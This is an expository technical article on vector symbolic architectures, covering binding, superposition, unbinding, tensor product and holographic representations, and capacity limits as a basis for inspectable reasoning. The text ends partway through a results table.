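# Vector symbolic architectures as a basis for inspectable reasoning

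## The problem of reading symbols in a neural network

Vector symbolic architectures (VSAs) are methods for storing symbols and the relations between them in long lists of numbers. Each symbol has its own list, typically between a few hundred and tens of thousands of numbers long, and a few fixed arithmetic operations combine these lists into new ones that represent records, sentences or trees. The field is also called hyperdimensional computing, and the lists are called hypervectors. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) traces most of the current interest to the search for alternatives to conventional computer hardware. Some researchers hope instead to work back from a vector to the symbols that went into it, which should be possible because the designer of a VSA chooses the operations and knows how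 to reverse them. Nobody can do this in general for the vectors inside an ordinary neural network.

### Why activations are hard to read

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The output is the unit's activation. The activations of a group of units, in a fixed order, make up a vector, which is also a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Later parts of the network receive information about the input only in this form.

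Symbols in a neural network are hard to read because of the form they take. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) shows two encodings of one sentence side by side: a syntax tree and a list of about fifty numbers that begins 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763. A linguist can point to the subject in the tree, but no entry in the list is the subject, the verb or anything else with a name.

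Neural networks are hard to read partly because they spread their information out. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, illustrates this with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input code is local, meaning that one unit stands for each letter in each of seven positions, so a single active unit can mean "there is a t in the fourth position". Its output code is distributed, meaning that the sounds share units. The vowel in "we" is a pattern over units for features such as "front", "tensed" and "nasal", and each of those units takes part in the patterns for many other sounds. Distributed codes can represent far more objects. If every object switches on ten units out of a hundred, separate groups of units allow ten objects, while overlapping patterns allow about 17 trillion. But as Kleyko and colleagues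 point out, nobody can interpret one component of a distributed code without knowing the state of the others. NETtalk's output was still legible because its designers had chosen and named the features, whereas the patterns a network develops in training come without names.

An example from McCoy and colleagues shows that the numbers in a network can be unreadable even when the structure behind them is simple. Let A, B and C be 1, 2 and 3, and let a pair of letters be the two numbers in order, so that CA is easily read from [3, 1] and AC from [1, 3]. Stretching, rotating and shifting the plane, for instance by sending every point (x, y) to (0.5x − 1.2y + 0.3, 0.9x + 0.4y − 0.7), turns CA into [0.6, 2.4] and AC into [−2.8, 1.4]. A person who does not know the transformation sees arbitrary decimals, even though the nine possible pairs still form a regular grid and the next layer of the network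 could undo the distortion with suitable weights.

### The binding problem

Researchers can still read some of the content, usually by assuming that a vector is the sum of vectors for the concepts present. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, has worked well for finding which concepts a network has registered, but it doesn't show how the concepts fit together. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum because addition ignores order, so a system with only the sum could not tell which animal is chasing the other. The same is true of 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and of "if P then Q" and "if Q then P".

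The binding problem, as cognitive scientists call it, is how a network can tie each piece of information to the right position or object. It also arises in vision. If the units for red, blue, square and circle are all active at once, the input could be a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle. Kleyko and colleagues describe a simpler case under the name "superposition catastrophe". If a network activates the units for the pair a and b, then adds those for the pair b and c, the end result is that a, b and c are all active. The pair a and c plus b alone would produce exactly the same state.

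### The challenge of 1988 and four answers

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this difficulty into a general argument against neural networks as theories of the mind. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* starts from the observation that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had only memorised an English phrase book might well know one sentence and not the other, since each entry can be learned without the rest. Real linguistic ability is systematic, and they argued that thought is too. They explained this by proposing that the thoughts the two sentences express consist of the same parts in a different arrangement.

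Classical symbol systems have such parts. When a machine writes "A&B" on a tape, the expression physically contains an "A", and what the machine does next depends on that. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in view, one node might bear the label "A&B" and another the label "A", with a connection between them. Those labels are notes for the human reader. Swap them and the network runs exactly as before. (The point matters for any claim to have read a network's mind, since a name on a diagram is no evidence that the machine uses what the name describes.)

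An obvious repair is to give each combination of a word and a position its own feature, so that "John loves Mary" becomes the set John-subject, loves, Mary-object. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised two objections. First, if the system also believes that Bill hates Sally, the pooled features fit equally well with John loving Sally and Bill hating Mary. Finer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would fix that, but their number soon approaches the number of sentences in the language. Second, Mary-object and Mary-subject are separate primitives that share only their spelling, so a system can have one without the other, which leaves systematicity unexplained.

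They conceded that a network could implement a classical symbol system, since one can build a Turing machine out of units. But then, they said, the explanation would lie in the symbols, and the network would be a kind of hardware. The challenge was therefore to account for structure without merely rebuilding a symbolic computer.

Smolensky wrote that his work on tensor products began as a response to this attack. He used separate vectors for a position, or role, and the thing that fills it. He bound the two by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, then added up the results for all the pairs of role and filler in the structure. The two sentences about cats and dogs use the same vector for "cats", but they receive different sums because "cats" multiplied by "subject" differs from "cats" multiplied by "object". Smolensky also rejected the idea that a network should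 only implement a symbolic system, because he thought such a network would be just as brittle as the symbolic system itself.

Vectors grow quickly under this scheme. Binding two vectors of 512 numbers gives 262,144 numbers, and binding a third, as a nested structure requires, gives about 134 million. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) keeps the length fixed with an operation called circular convolution, which adds up the products along diagonals to leave only as many numbers as each original vector had. A bound pair is then an ordinary vector that can be part of a larger structure. The compression loses information, so unbinding returns a distorted copy, and the system needs a separate memory of clean vectors to recognise it. Plate judged that enough information survives to be useful, since 512 numbers can comfortably hold three pairs of items from a stock of 1,024.

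Kanerva (1997), in *Fully Distributed Representation*, did the same with strings of 10,000 bits. His example is a database record for Pat Smith, male, aged 66. A conventional record keeps the name in bits 1 to 60, the sex in bit 61 and the age in bits 62 to 68, and a program needs this layout to read the record. Kanerva's version has no fields, and every bit carries a little information about all three. Gayler (1998), in *Multiplicative Binding, Representation Operators & Analogy*, proposed a simpler form of binding, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

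Gayler coined the name "vector symbolic architectures" in 2003 in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, a reply to the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who had restated the problem of structure for theories of the brain. Jackendoff's example was the sentence "The little star's beside a big star". Gayler counted roughly 130 elements and 160 relations in its full linguistic analysis, all of which a listener assembles in the time it takes to hear the sentence. The representation must also keep the two stars distinct, but adding the vector for "star" to itself gives only a longer copy of that vector. Gayler proposed binding each star to its own properties and to a tag computed from them. He acknowledged that although the operations could represent such a structure, no existing system could determine from a sentence which structure to build. *Hyperdimensional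 Computing* (Kanerva, 2009) later grouped these models under its title, which is the other common name for them.

*On being systematically connectionist* (1994), a paper in *Mind and Language* on whether such models met the challenge, found it generally unclear whether those of the time, including Smolensky's, showed what their supporters claimed. The disagreement is understandable. A VSA that can encode "cats chase dogs" can encode "dogs chase cats" by the same steps, so the encoding is systematic by construction. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted constituents that are literally parts of the whole, and no part of the summed vector is the word "cats", which has to be computed from the vector. That may be good enough for an engineer who wants to read the contents, provided the computation is reliable.

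### Why random vectors can serve as symbols

Most of these schemes pick the vectors for their basic symbols at random, which works because of a fact about spaces with many dimensions. The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal, or at right angles.

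If two vectors each have d entries, and each entry is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, then the product of each pair of corresponding entries is also +1 or −1 with equal chance. The sum of these d products averages zero, with a standard deviation of √d. Both vectors have length √d, so the formula divides the sum by d, and the similarity has a standard deviation of 1/√d. This is 0.1 with 100 dimensions and 0.01 with 10,000. Kanerva gives the equivalent figure for bits. Two random 10,000-bit words differ in half their places on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005 of the total.

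Any two long random vectors are almost certain to be nearly orthogonal. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on coin tosses, implies that among ten billion random vectors of 10,000 entries, the chance that any pair has a similarity above 0.1 or below -0.1 is less than two percent. A designer who needs a new symbol can therefore draw another random vector without adding a dimension or checking the existing vectors.

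Near-orthogonality also makes damaged vectors recognisable. When Kanerva merges three random words by majority vote in each position, the result differs from each of the three in a quarter of its positions. An unrelated word differs from the result in half, a gap of fifty standard deviations. A badly corrupted vector can therefore still be clearly closer to its original than to anything else in the list.

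All this depends on the vectors being random, which suits unrelated symbols. Kleyko and colleagues note that for many problems, assigning vectors fully at random leads to no useful behaviour. For example, the vector for the number 66 should presumably be closer to the vector for 65 than to the vector for 3. Vectors that a network has learned from data are not random.

### Transformers and the tools for reading them

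The networks that people most want to read today are transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention computes how relevant other tokens are to the current one (in most language models, only earlier tokens count) and mixes in information from them in proportion. A small network then processes each token's vector separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the latest token's hidden state at the top layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts all the weights to improve these predictions, but nobody specifies how a hidden state should record that the cats are chasing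 and the dogs are running.

Researchers therefore try to interpret the network after it has been trained. A probe is a small model that they train to predict a property, such as whether a noun is the subject, from hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction matches one concept. Activation patching tests whether the model relies on the information in a hidden state by replacing that state with one from a run on a different input and checking whether the output changes.

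McCoy and colleagues observe that the first two methods fit the additive picture of the linear representation hypothesis, which by itself does not distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". In both methods, a person also supplies the names after the fact, either by choosing a property to test or by studying examples and deciding what a direction means. A VSA starts with the names and has an explicit operation for binding. Does a known algebra make a system's reasoning inspectable, and how much capability does the system lose?

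## Binding, superposition and unbinding

Reading a hypervector means reversing the operations that produced it, so the reader has to know what they were. All VSAs use much the same operations, but they differ in the numbers they store and in how they multiply. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in Gayler's scheme, Multiply-Add-Permute (MAP). Its basic hypervectors have d entries, each +1 or −1. We write a(i) for entry i of the vector a.

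### The operations

Similarity is the cosine measure from the previous section, sim(a, b) = Σ a(i)b(i) / (|a||b|), where |a| is the length of a. For vectors of +1s and −1s, it equals the share of entries that match minus the share that differ.

Superposition adds vectors entry by entry: s(i) = a(i) + b(i) + c(i). The sum is similar to each vector added. For n unrelated vectors of equal length, that similarity is about 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three vectors and 0.32 for ten. Many schemes then rescale the sum or round its entries to permitted values, and rounding loses some information.

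Binding multiplies two vectors component by component, so (a ⊗ b)(i) = a(i)b(i). The product resembles neither a nor b, but Kleyko and colleagues note that products of similar vectors are similar. If the similarity is 0.8 between a and a′ and 0.5 between b and b′, it is about 0.4 between a ⊗ b and a′ ⊗ b′. A query can therefore succeed with a near-synonym of the role, such as "monetary unit" for "currency", if the designer gave the two words similar vectors.

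Unbinding, written ⊘, uses one factor to recover the other from the bound pair: a ⊘ (a ⊗ b) = b. Binding in MAP is self-inverse, meaning that multiplying by a a second time recovers b, because a(i)a(i) is always 1.

Permutation, written ρ, reorders a vector's entries in a fixed way. It is usually a cyclic shift, ρ(a)(i) = a(i − 1), which moves the last entry to the front. The result is unlike the original vector, and the opposite shift, ρ⁻¹, restores the original exactly.

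Clean-up compares a noisy vector x with every entry in the codebook and returns the entry c with the highest sim(x, c). Kleyko and colleagues observe that if an unwanted by-product of unbinding is in the codebook, clean-up treats it as a possible answer rather than as noise. Clean-up also always returns an entry, even when none is correct. For example, a query for the adverb in a sentence without one still returns the nearest word, and its low similarity is the only sign that the answer is worthless.

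### One pair, then two

Here is a binding with eight entries.

| Vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| subject | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| cats | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| subject ⊗ cats | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The bottom row agrees with "subject" in four places and differs in four, so their similarity is 0. The same is true of "cats". Multiplying the bottom row by "subject" gives +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, which is exactly "cats".

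Now add a second pair.

| Vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| object | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| dogs | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| object ⊗ dogs | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| sum of the two pairs | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| subject ⊗ sum | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 | −2 |

The last row should be "cats", but half its entries are zero. The row is the sum of "cats" and a crosstalk vector, subject ⊗ object ⊗ dogs, which is −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1. Entries double where the crosstalk agrees with "cats" and cancel where it disagrees. The row's similarity is still 0.71 to "cats" and 0 to "dogs", so clean-up correctly returns "cats".

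Eight entries are far too few for this to be reliable. Only positions 3, 5, 6 and 8 still carry information, so any other word that matches "cats" in those four positions would tie with it. A random word has a one in sixteen chance of doing so. With 10,000 entries, about 5,000 would still carry information, and a random word would almost never match "cats" in all of them.

### Querying a sentence

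The full sentence "cats chase dogs" is the sum

s = subject ⊗ cats + verb ⊗ chase + object ⊗ dogs.

Multiplying it by "subject" gives

subject ⊗ s = cats + subject ⊗ verb ⊗ chase + subject ⊗ object ⊗ dogs.

The first term is the signal and the other two are crosstalk. Suppose d is 10,000 and clean-up leaves out the division by length. The signal scores exactly 10,000 against "cats". Each crosstalk term adds a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, so the two together have a standard deviation of 141. All three terms are random against "dogs", and their combined standard deviation is 173, less than a fiftieth of the right word's score.

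The same construction distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". The two sentences share only the pair verb ⊗ chase, so their similarity is about one third.

*Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) expands a query in the same way for holographic reduced representations (HRR), which bind by circular convolution. The paper encodes a small dog as SIZE bound to SMALL plus SPECIES bound to DOG, and then unbinds SIZE. The species pair becomes crosstalk, as it would in MAP, but the size pair returns only an approximation of SMALL because SIZE doesn't quite cancel. An HRR query therefore has two sources of error, crosstalk and inexact cancellation, and the second is present even when the vector holds a single pair.

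### How the schemes multiply

*A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) compares eleven implementations, which differ mostly in how they bind vectors. The table lists the main ones, along with Smolensky's tensor product representation (TPR). "Exact" describes unbinding a single pair. When several pairs are summed, only the TPR can avoid crosstalk entirely.

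| Scheme | Entries | Binding | Unbinding a single pair | Length after binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product (TPR) | real numbers | every entry times every entry | exact | grows from d to d², then d³ |
| HRR | random real numbers with variance 1/d | circular convolution | approximate | stays at d |
| Fourier HRR | complex numbers of size 1 | entry-by-entry multiplication, which adds angles | exact | stays at d |
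| MAP | +1 and −1 | entry-by-entry multiplication | exact | stays at d |
| Binary Spatter Codes | 0 and 1 | exclusive or | exact | stays at d |

A TPR avoids crosstalk by giving each role a second vector for reading out its filler. The dot product of this unbinding vector is 1 with its own role and 0 with every other role. Suppose the roles are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with unbinding vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1). If the fillers are (2, 3) and (5, −1), the two outer products add up to a matrix with rows (7, 5) and (2, −1). The dot products of these rows with (1, −1) are 7 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3, which give the first filler, (2, 3). The second unbinding vector gives the second filler, (5, −1), in the same way. Unbinding vectors exist only if the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so role vectors with d entries allow at most d roles.

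HRR replaces the matrix with sums along its wrapped diagonals: c(j) = Σ a(k)b(j − k), where the sum runs over k and positions start at 0 and wrap around. With three entries, c(0) is a(0)b(0) + a(1)b(2) + a(2)b(1). Each of the nine products goes into exactly one of the three sums. Unbinding uses circular correlation, Σ a(k)c(k + j), which is the same as convolving c with a copy of a whose entries after the first are reversed.

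Unbinding with the reversed copy of a works because convolving a with that copy gives approximately the vector (1, 0, 0, …), which leaves any vector unchanged under convolution. The first entry is the sum of the squares of a's entries, which is close to 1. Every other entry is a sum of unrelated products and is close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. These small nonzero values cause the error in the recovered filler.

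An exact inverse usually exists too, but Schlegel and colleagues report that the approximate one is less sensitive to noise. The Fourier transform, which rewrites a vector as a set of waves, turns convolution into multiplication at each frequency. Exact unbinding therefore divides by each frequency's strength, which magnifies any noise where that strength is close to zero.

Fourier HRR sets every strength to 1 and lets only the angles vary. Binding adds the angles, unbinding subtracts them with no error, and similarity is the average cosine of the angle differences. If the angles are limited to 0 and 180 degrees, the entries are +1 and −1, and binding is the same as in MAP. Binary Spatter Codes, which Kanerva developed in the mid-1990s, write these values as 0 and 1. They replace multiplication with exclusive or (1 if the two bits differ, 0 if they match) and the sum with a majority vote.

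*Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations* (Angioli, Kymn and colleagues, 2025) tests a modular scheme in which each vector entry is one of r evenly spaced angles, stored as an integer. With r = 2 the scheme is a binary spatter code, and as r grows it approaches Fourier HRR. In classification tests, the modular scheme matched the accuracy of binary codes with as little as a quarter of the memory.

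Researchers do not fully agree on what should count as binding. In one sparse binary scheme that Kleyko and colleagues describe, the result remains similar to its inputs, so one can identify them without unbinding, by comparing the result directly with the codebook.

### The dollar of Mexico

So far each operation has stored a fact or retrieved one. Kanerva (2010), in *What We Mean When We Say "What's the Dollar of Mexico?"*, took up a question that calls for an inference. People answer "the peso" without trouble, although the dollar isn't Mexican. The method starts with two records:

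USA = name ⊗ usa + currency ⊗ dollar + capital ⊗ washington

MEXICO = name ⊗ mexico + currency ⊗ peso + capital ⊗ mexico_city

Multiply the two records together. The result F contains nine products, since each of three pairs meets each of three others. In three of the products the roles are the same and cancel. For instance, currency ⊗ dollar ⊗ currency ⊗ peso becomes dollar ⊗ peso. Hence

F = usa ⊗ mexico + dollar ⊗ peso + washington ⊗ mexico_city + six mixed products.

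A mixed product such as name ⊗ usa ⊗ currency ⊗ peso resembles nothing in the codebook. Multiplying F by "dollar" produces the term dollar ⊗ dollar ⊗ peso, which reduces to "peso", and eight other terms that are noise. The result's similarity to "peso" is about one third. In vectors with 10,000 entries, unrelated words have a similarity close to zero, so clean-up easily finds "peso".

The calculation combines two complete records without looking up which role the dollar fills or extracting the peso from Mexico's record. The same F can also be used to answer "What is the Washington of Mexico?" and, in the other direction, "What is the peso of the United States?" Each further question takes one multiplication. The inference depends on a lot of preparation, because somebody had to describe both countries with the same roles. It can also give an ambiguous answer. If the first country is Singapore,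 whose name and capital are the same word, asking for "the Singapore of Mexico" returns the sum of Mexico and Mexico City. Both are reasonable answers, but clean-up reports only one.

Schlegel and colleagues point out that this procedure needs a self-inverse binding. With HRR, "currency" convolved with itself does not cancel. Their alternative is to unbind "dollar" from the American record, which gives an approximation of "currency", and then unbind that approximation from the Mexican record. A designer can also keep the one-vector method by convolving the Mexican record with the approximate inverse of the American one. The approximate inverse of a sum is the sum of the approximate inverses, so the matching roles nearly cancel as before.

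A mapping vector can also be derived from examples. *Large Patterns Make Great Symbols* (Kanerva, 1998) uses facts of the form "x is the mother of y", each paired with its consequence, "x is the parent of y". If the record for the fact binds x and y to the roles "mother" and "child of mother", and the record for the consequence binds them to "parent" and "child of parent", then multiplying the two records leaves mother ⊗ parent, the corresponding product for the child roles, and mixed terms that depend on the people's names. When one adds these results over several examples, the role products reinforce each other but the mixed terms do not. Multiplying a new mother-of record by the sum gives a noisy parent-of record, and Kanerva showed that the mapping carries over to new cases. The rule is itself a hypervector, and someone who knows the roles can query it like any other record.

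### Sequences and trees

Permutation can mark position in a sequence. The word "cat" becomes c + ρ(a) + ρ²(t), where ρ shuffles a vector once and ρ² shuffles it twice, and "act" becomes a + ρ(c) + ρ²(t). Applying the reverse shuffle twice and cleaning up the result recovers the third letter. Shuffling the whole vector once and adding a new letter puts that letter in front.

Multiplying the shuffled letters instead of adding them has quite different effects. The product c ⊗ ρ(a) ⊗ ρ²(t) is nearly orthogonal to the product for any word that differs by even one letter. Kleyko and colleagues describe its use for short runs of symbols, which a program can then count in a longer text. The product is a good label for "cat", but recovering one letter by unbinding requires the other two. (With none of the letters known, the reader has to search the possible combinations.)

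Joffe and Eliasmith mark positions in HRR by repeated binding, with a vector ONE for the first place, ONE bound to itself for the second, and so on. Binding an entire list to ONE moves every item one place along without reading any of them. Fractional powers extend the idea to points in space, so binding can shift a whole scene sideways. This scheme fails if binding is self-inverse, as it is in MAP. There, ONE ⊗ ONE is a vector of +1s, so the third place would have the same code as the first, and the fourth the same code as the second.

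Binding is commutative in every scheme in the table except the TPR, so a ⊗ b equals b ⊗ a. This is harmless when one factor is clearly a role and the other a filler. But encoding the chase simply as cats ⊗ dogs loses who chases whom, which is the problem binding was meant to solve. Kleyko and colleagues give the usual remedy for arrows in a graph, which is to shuffle the vector at one end, so that cats ⊗ ρ(dogs) differs from dogs ⊗ ρ(cats).

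Trees show how bad the confusion can get. Let a tree be left ⊗ (its left branch) + right ⊗ (its right branch), and suppose that the left branch holds the leaves w and x and the right branch holds y and z. Multiplying out gives

left ⊗ left ⊗ w + left ⊗ right ⊗ x + right ⊗ left ⊗ y + right ⊗ right ⊗ z.

Since left ⊗ right equals right ⊗ left, x and y have the same address and a reader can't tell them apart. In MAP, left ⊗ left and right ⊗ right also cancel to a row of +1s, so the vector reduces to w + z + left ⊗ right ⊗ (x + y), and the positions of w and z are lost. Shuffling each branch before binding it fixes both problems. The address of x is then left ⊗ ρ(right), and the address of y is right ⊗ ρ(left). To find x, the reader unbinds "left", reverses the shuffle and unbinds "right".

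Some schemes bind by matrix multiplication, which depends on order, so they can represent order without shuffling. Schlegel and colleagues estimate that binding vectors of d entries this way takes about d² steps, compared with d for entry-by-entry multiplication and d log d for circular convolution.

Roles that belong to a particular relation also help to keep levels apart. Kleyko and colleagues give Plate's encoding of an episode in which Spot bit Jane, causing Jane to flee from Spot. The biting is a vector of its own,

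BITE = bite + spot + jane + biter ⊗ spot + bitten ⊗ jane,

and FLEE has the same form. The complete episode is

cause + BITE + FLEE + antecedent ⊗ BITE + consequent ⊗ FLEE,

leaving out the rescaling after each sum. The unbound copies of "spot" and "jane" add nothing about who did what. Plate included them so that the episode would resemble other episodes about the same characters, which helps when searching a memory for something similar, at the price of extra crosstalk. To ask who did the biting, the reader unbinds "antecedent" to get a noisy copy of BITE and then unbinds "biter". If BITE is itself in the codebook, clean-up can restore it between the two steps. Otherwise the noise from both levels ends up in the answer.

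### Compression and its price

The schemes all build their bindings from the outer product of two vectors, which contains all d² products of their entries. MAP keeps the d products on the main diagonal, and so do Binary Spatter Codes when 0 and 1 are written as +1 and −1. HRR uses all d² products but adds them into d sums. Fourier HRR performs the same operation as HRR in the frequency domain.

Each of these choices amounts to a fixed grid of weights W applied to the outer products. The vector for a structure with fillers f and roles r is then

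W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where ⊗ now stands for the outer product and b is a constant, zero in these schemes. McCoy and colleagues call this a linearly transformed TPR, and report that all major VSAs are special cases of it. Because W is linear, compressing each pair and then adding gives the same vector as adding first and compressing once. The equivalence covers binding and addition but not every later step. The majority vote in Binary Spatter Codes, for example, is not linear. The result also means that finding such a structure in some network would not show which VSA the network resembled.

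If W is invertible, no information is lost and the vector is a TPR in different coordinates. Compressing d² numbers to d does lose information. Two arbitrary fillers contain 2d independent numbers, and no linear readout can recover all of them from d. A VSA can recover its fillers only because they come from a finite list, so the reader needs just enough information to pick the right entry. A TPR with linearly independent roles can store arbitrary fillers and needs a codebook only to name them.

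Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, calculated the error that compression causes before clean-up, for every binding that is a weighted sum of products. They used random fillers and roles whose entries have a variance of 1. If the readout preserves the strength of the signal and the weights meet a mild condition, storing L pairs of vectors of length d in a vector of length D gives each recovered entry a mean squared error of at least about dL/D, plus a constant that does not depend on L. When D equals d, this minimum error grows by about 1 with each extra pair, which equals the variance of the signal.

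HRR comes close to this limit, with an error of L + 2/d. Hiratani and Sompolinsky also searched by computer for better weights, starting from random ones. For a single pair of 48-number vectors, the search repeatedly converged on a pattern of eight-by-eight blocks, which they traced to the octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. A binding built from octonions has an error of L − 3/4. For one pair, this is 0.25, compared with about 1 for HRR, but for ten pairs it is 9.25, compared with about 10. With many pairs, even random weights do about as well.

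Exact unbinding also has limited benefit. In MAP the error is L − 1, which is zero for one pair, but each added pair increases it just as much. A longer bound vector helps much more, since doubling its length D roughly halves the error. At D = d², the full length of a tensor product, the error bound is only about L/d.

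## Noise and capacity: how much can be read from one vector

If a MAP vector holds ten pairs, the error in each recovered entry has nine times the variance of the signal, so a single entry gives very little evidence about the filler. Clean-up still works because it combines the evidence from all d entries. The number of pairs a vector can hold before clean-up starts to fail depends on d and the size of the codebook.

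### The chance of a wrong reading

Suppose a MAP vector is the sum of k pairs, with random roles and fillers, and the codebook has N entries. The reader multiplies the vector by one role and takes the dot product of the result with every codebook entry. As in the query about cats and dogs, the right filler scores d plus crosstalk. Each of the other k − 1 pairs contributes noise with a standard deviation of √d, and because variances add, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of √(d(k − 1)), or roughly √(dk). A wrong entry's score is only noise, also with a standard deviation of √(dk).

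The right entry is therefore ahead by s = d/√(dk) = √(d/k) standard deviations on average. Reading fails if any of the N − 1 wrong entries scores higher. The right entry's lead over a particular wrong entry averages d, with a standard deviation of about √(2dk) because both scores are noisy. The wrong entry scores higher with probability Q(s/√2), where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Multiplying this probability by N − 1 gives an upper limit on the chance of a reading error.

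Suppose d and N are both 1,000 and k is 20. The right entry scores about 1,000 against a noise spread of 141, so s is 7.07 and s/√2 is 5. The chance that a given wrong entry outscores the right one is Q(5), or 2.9 in ten million. Multiplying by the 999 wrong entries gives an upper limit of 2.9 in 10,000 on the chance of a misreading. The actual error is about 2 in 10,000, because the multiplication counts a misreading more than once when several wrong entries outscore the right one. A reader who queries all 20 roles will get them all right in about 99.6 percent of such vectors.

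With 100 pairs, the right entry still scores about 1,000, but the noise spread is 316 and s falls to 3.16. The highest of 999 noise scores is typically 3.2 standard deviations above zero, or about 1,025. The right entry and the highest-scoring wrong entry now score about the same, and 53 percent of readings are wrong. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9 percent of the time, so the vector still contains plenty of information. Accuracy falls steeply between these two cases, with an error rate of just under 1 percent at 30 pairs and 12 percent at 50.

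### Two general results

The exact figures above come from a formula that Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, derived for sequences and that applies equally to pairs with random roles:

P(correct) = ∫ φ(h) Φ(h + s)^(N−1) dh, with s = √(d/k).

Here h is the noise in the right entry's score, measured in standard deviations, and φ is its normal density. Given h, Φ(h + s) is the chance that any one wrong entry scores lower than the right one, and raising it to the power N − 1 gives the chance that all the wrong entries do.

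The formula assumes that every entry of every vector is drawn independently from the same distribution. It also assumes that binding preserves the mean and variance and produces vectors that behave like new random ones. It treats the total noise as normally distributed, which requires a large d and more than one stored item. Under those conditions, whether the entries are signs, real numbers or angles makes no difference, provided a complex entry counts as two numbers. The formula matched simulations of several VSAs. Frady and colleagues also trained a network to choose its own vectors for the task, and those vectors did no better than random ones.

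When errors are rare, a simpler approximation puts the error at no more than about ½(N − 1)e^(−s²/4). Solving for the length gives d ≈ 4k ln((N − 1)/2ε) for an error of ε. The required length grows in proportion to the number of pairs but only with the logarithm of the codebook size. At an error of 1 percent, going from a thousand symbols to a million takes about 64 percent more dimensions. The approximation overestimates the required length. At N = 1,000 it gives 43 dimensions per pair, whereas the full formula gives about 33 for the same error.

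In *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023) prove how many dimensions suffice without using the normal approximation. Their guarantees cover all the symbols at once, with a total failure probability of δ. The entries of the atomic vectors must be independent random signs. The table gives some of the results in the notation used here, up to constant factors.

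| Task | Sufficient dimensions | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how many items a sum holds, within a fraction ε | log(1/δ)/ε² | no rounding |
| Test whether a symbol is among k items | k log(N/δ) | one rounding to ±1, after adding everything |
| Test whether a role–filler pair is among k pairs | k log(N/δ) | the same, with separate lists of roles and fillers, and each role used once |
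| Test whether a symbol is in a given place in a sequence of L sets, with k items in all | kL log(LN/δ) | one rounding |
| Estimate the number of items when each is a product of b vectors | C^(b log b) (log(bk/εδ))^(b+1)/ε² | no rounding; C is a constant |

The second and third rows have the same form as the approximation above, which is reassuring given how different the assumptions are. But a designer can't pick a vector length from these bounds, because the proofs leave the constants unspecified. The bound in the last row grows very quickly with b, but it is only an upper limit on the vector length that products of many vectors require.

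A vector's capacity can also be measured in bits. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad, 2026) treats each unbinding from a vector of k pairs as a noisy channel in which the signal has 1/k of the noise's power. This limits the total to k(d/2) log₂(1 + 1/k) bits for a d-dimensional vector, which rises from 0.5 bits per dimension for one pair to only 0.72 for very many. Adding pairs mostly divides the same information among more and noisier slots. Frady and colleagues found a maximum of about half a bit per dimension, but a vector reaches it only when it is so full that single readings are unreliable. Filling vectors to their capacity in bits therefore makes them hard to inspect.

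### What experiments found

Schlegel and colleagues also measured capacity in their comparison of eleven VSAs. They drew 1,000 random vectors as a codebook, combined between 2 and 50 items or pairs, and looked for the smallest number of dimensions that gave 99 percent accuracy. The table gives their results for 15 items and for 15 pairs, omitting one sparse scheme that has no unbinding operation.

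| Scheme | Dimensions for 15 items | Dimensions for 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier HRR | 330 | 340 |
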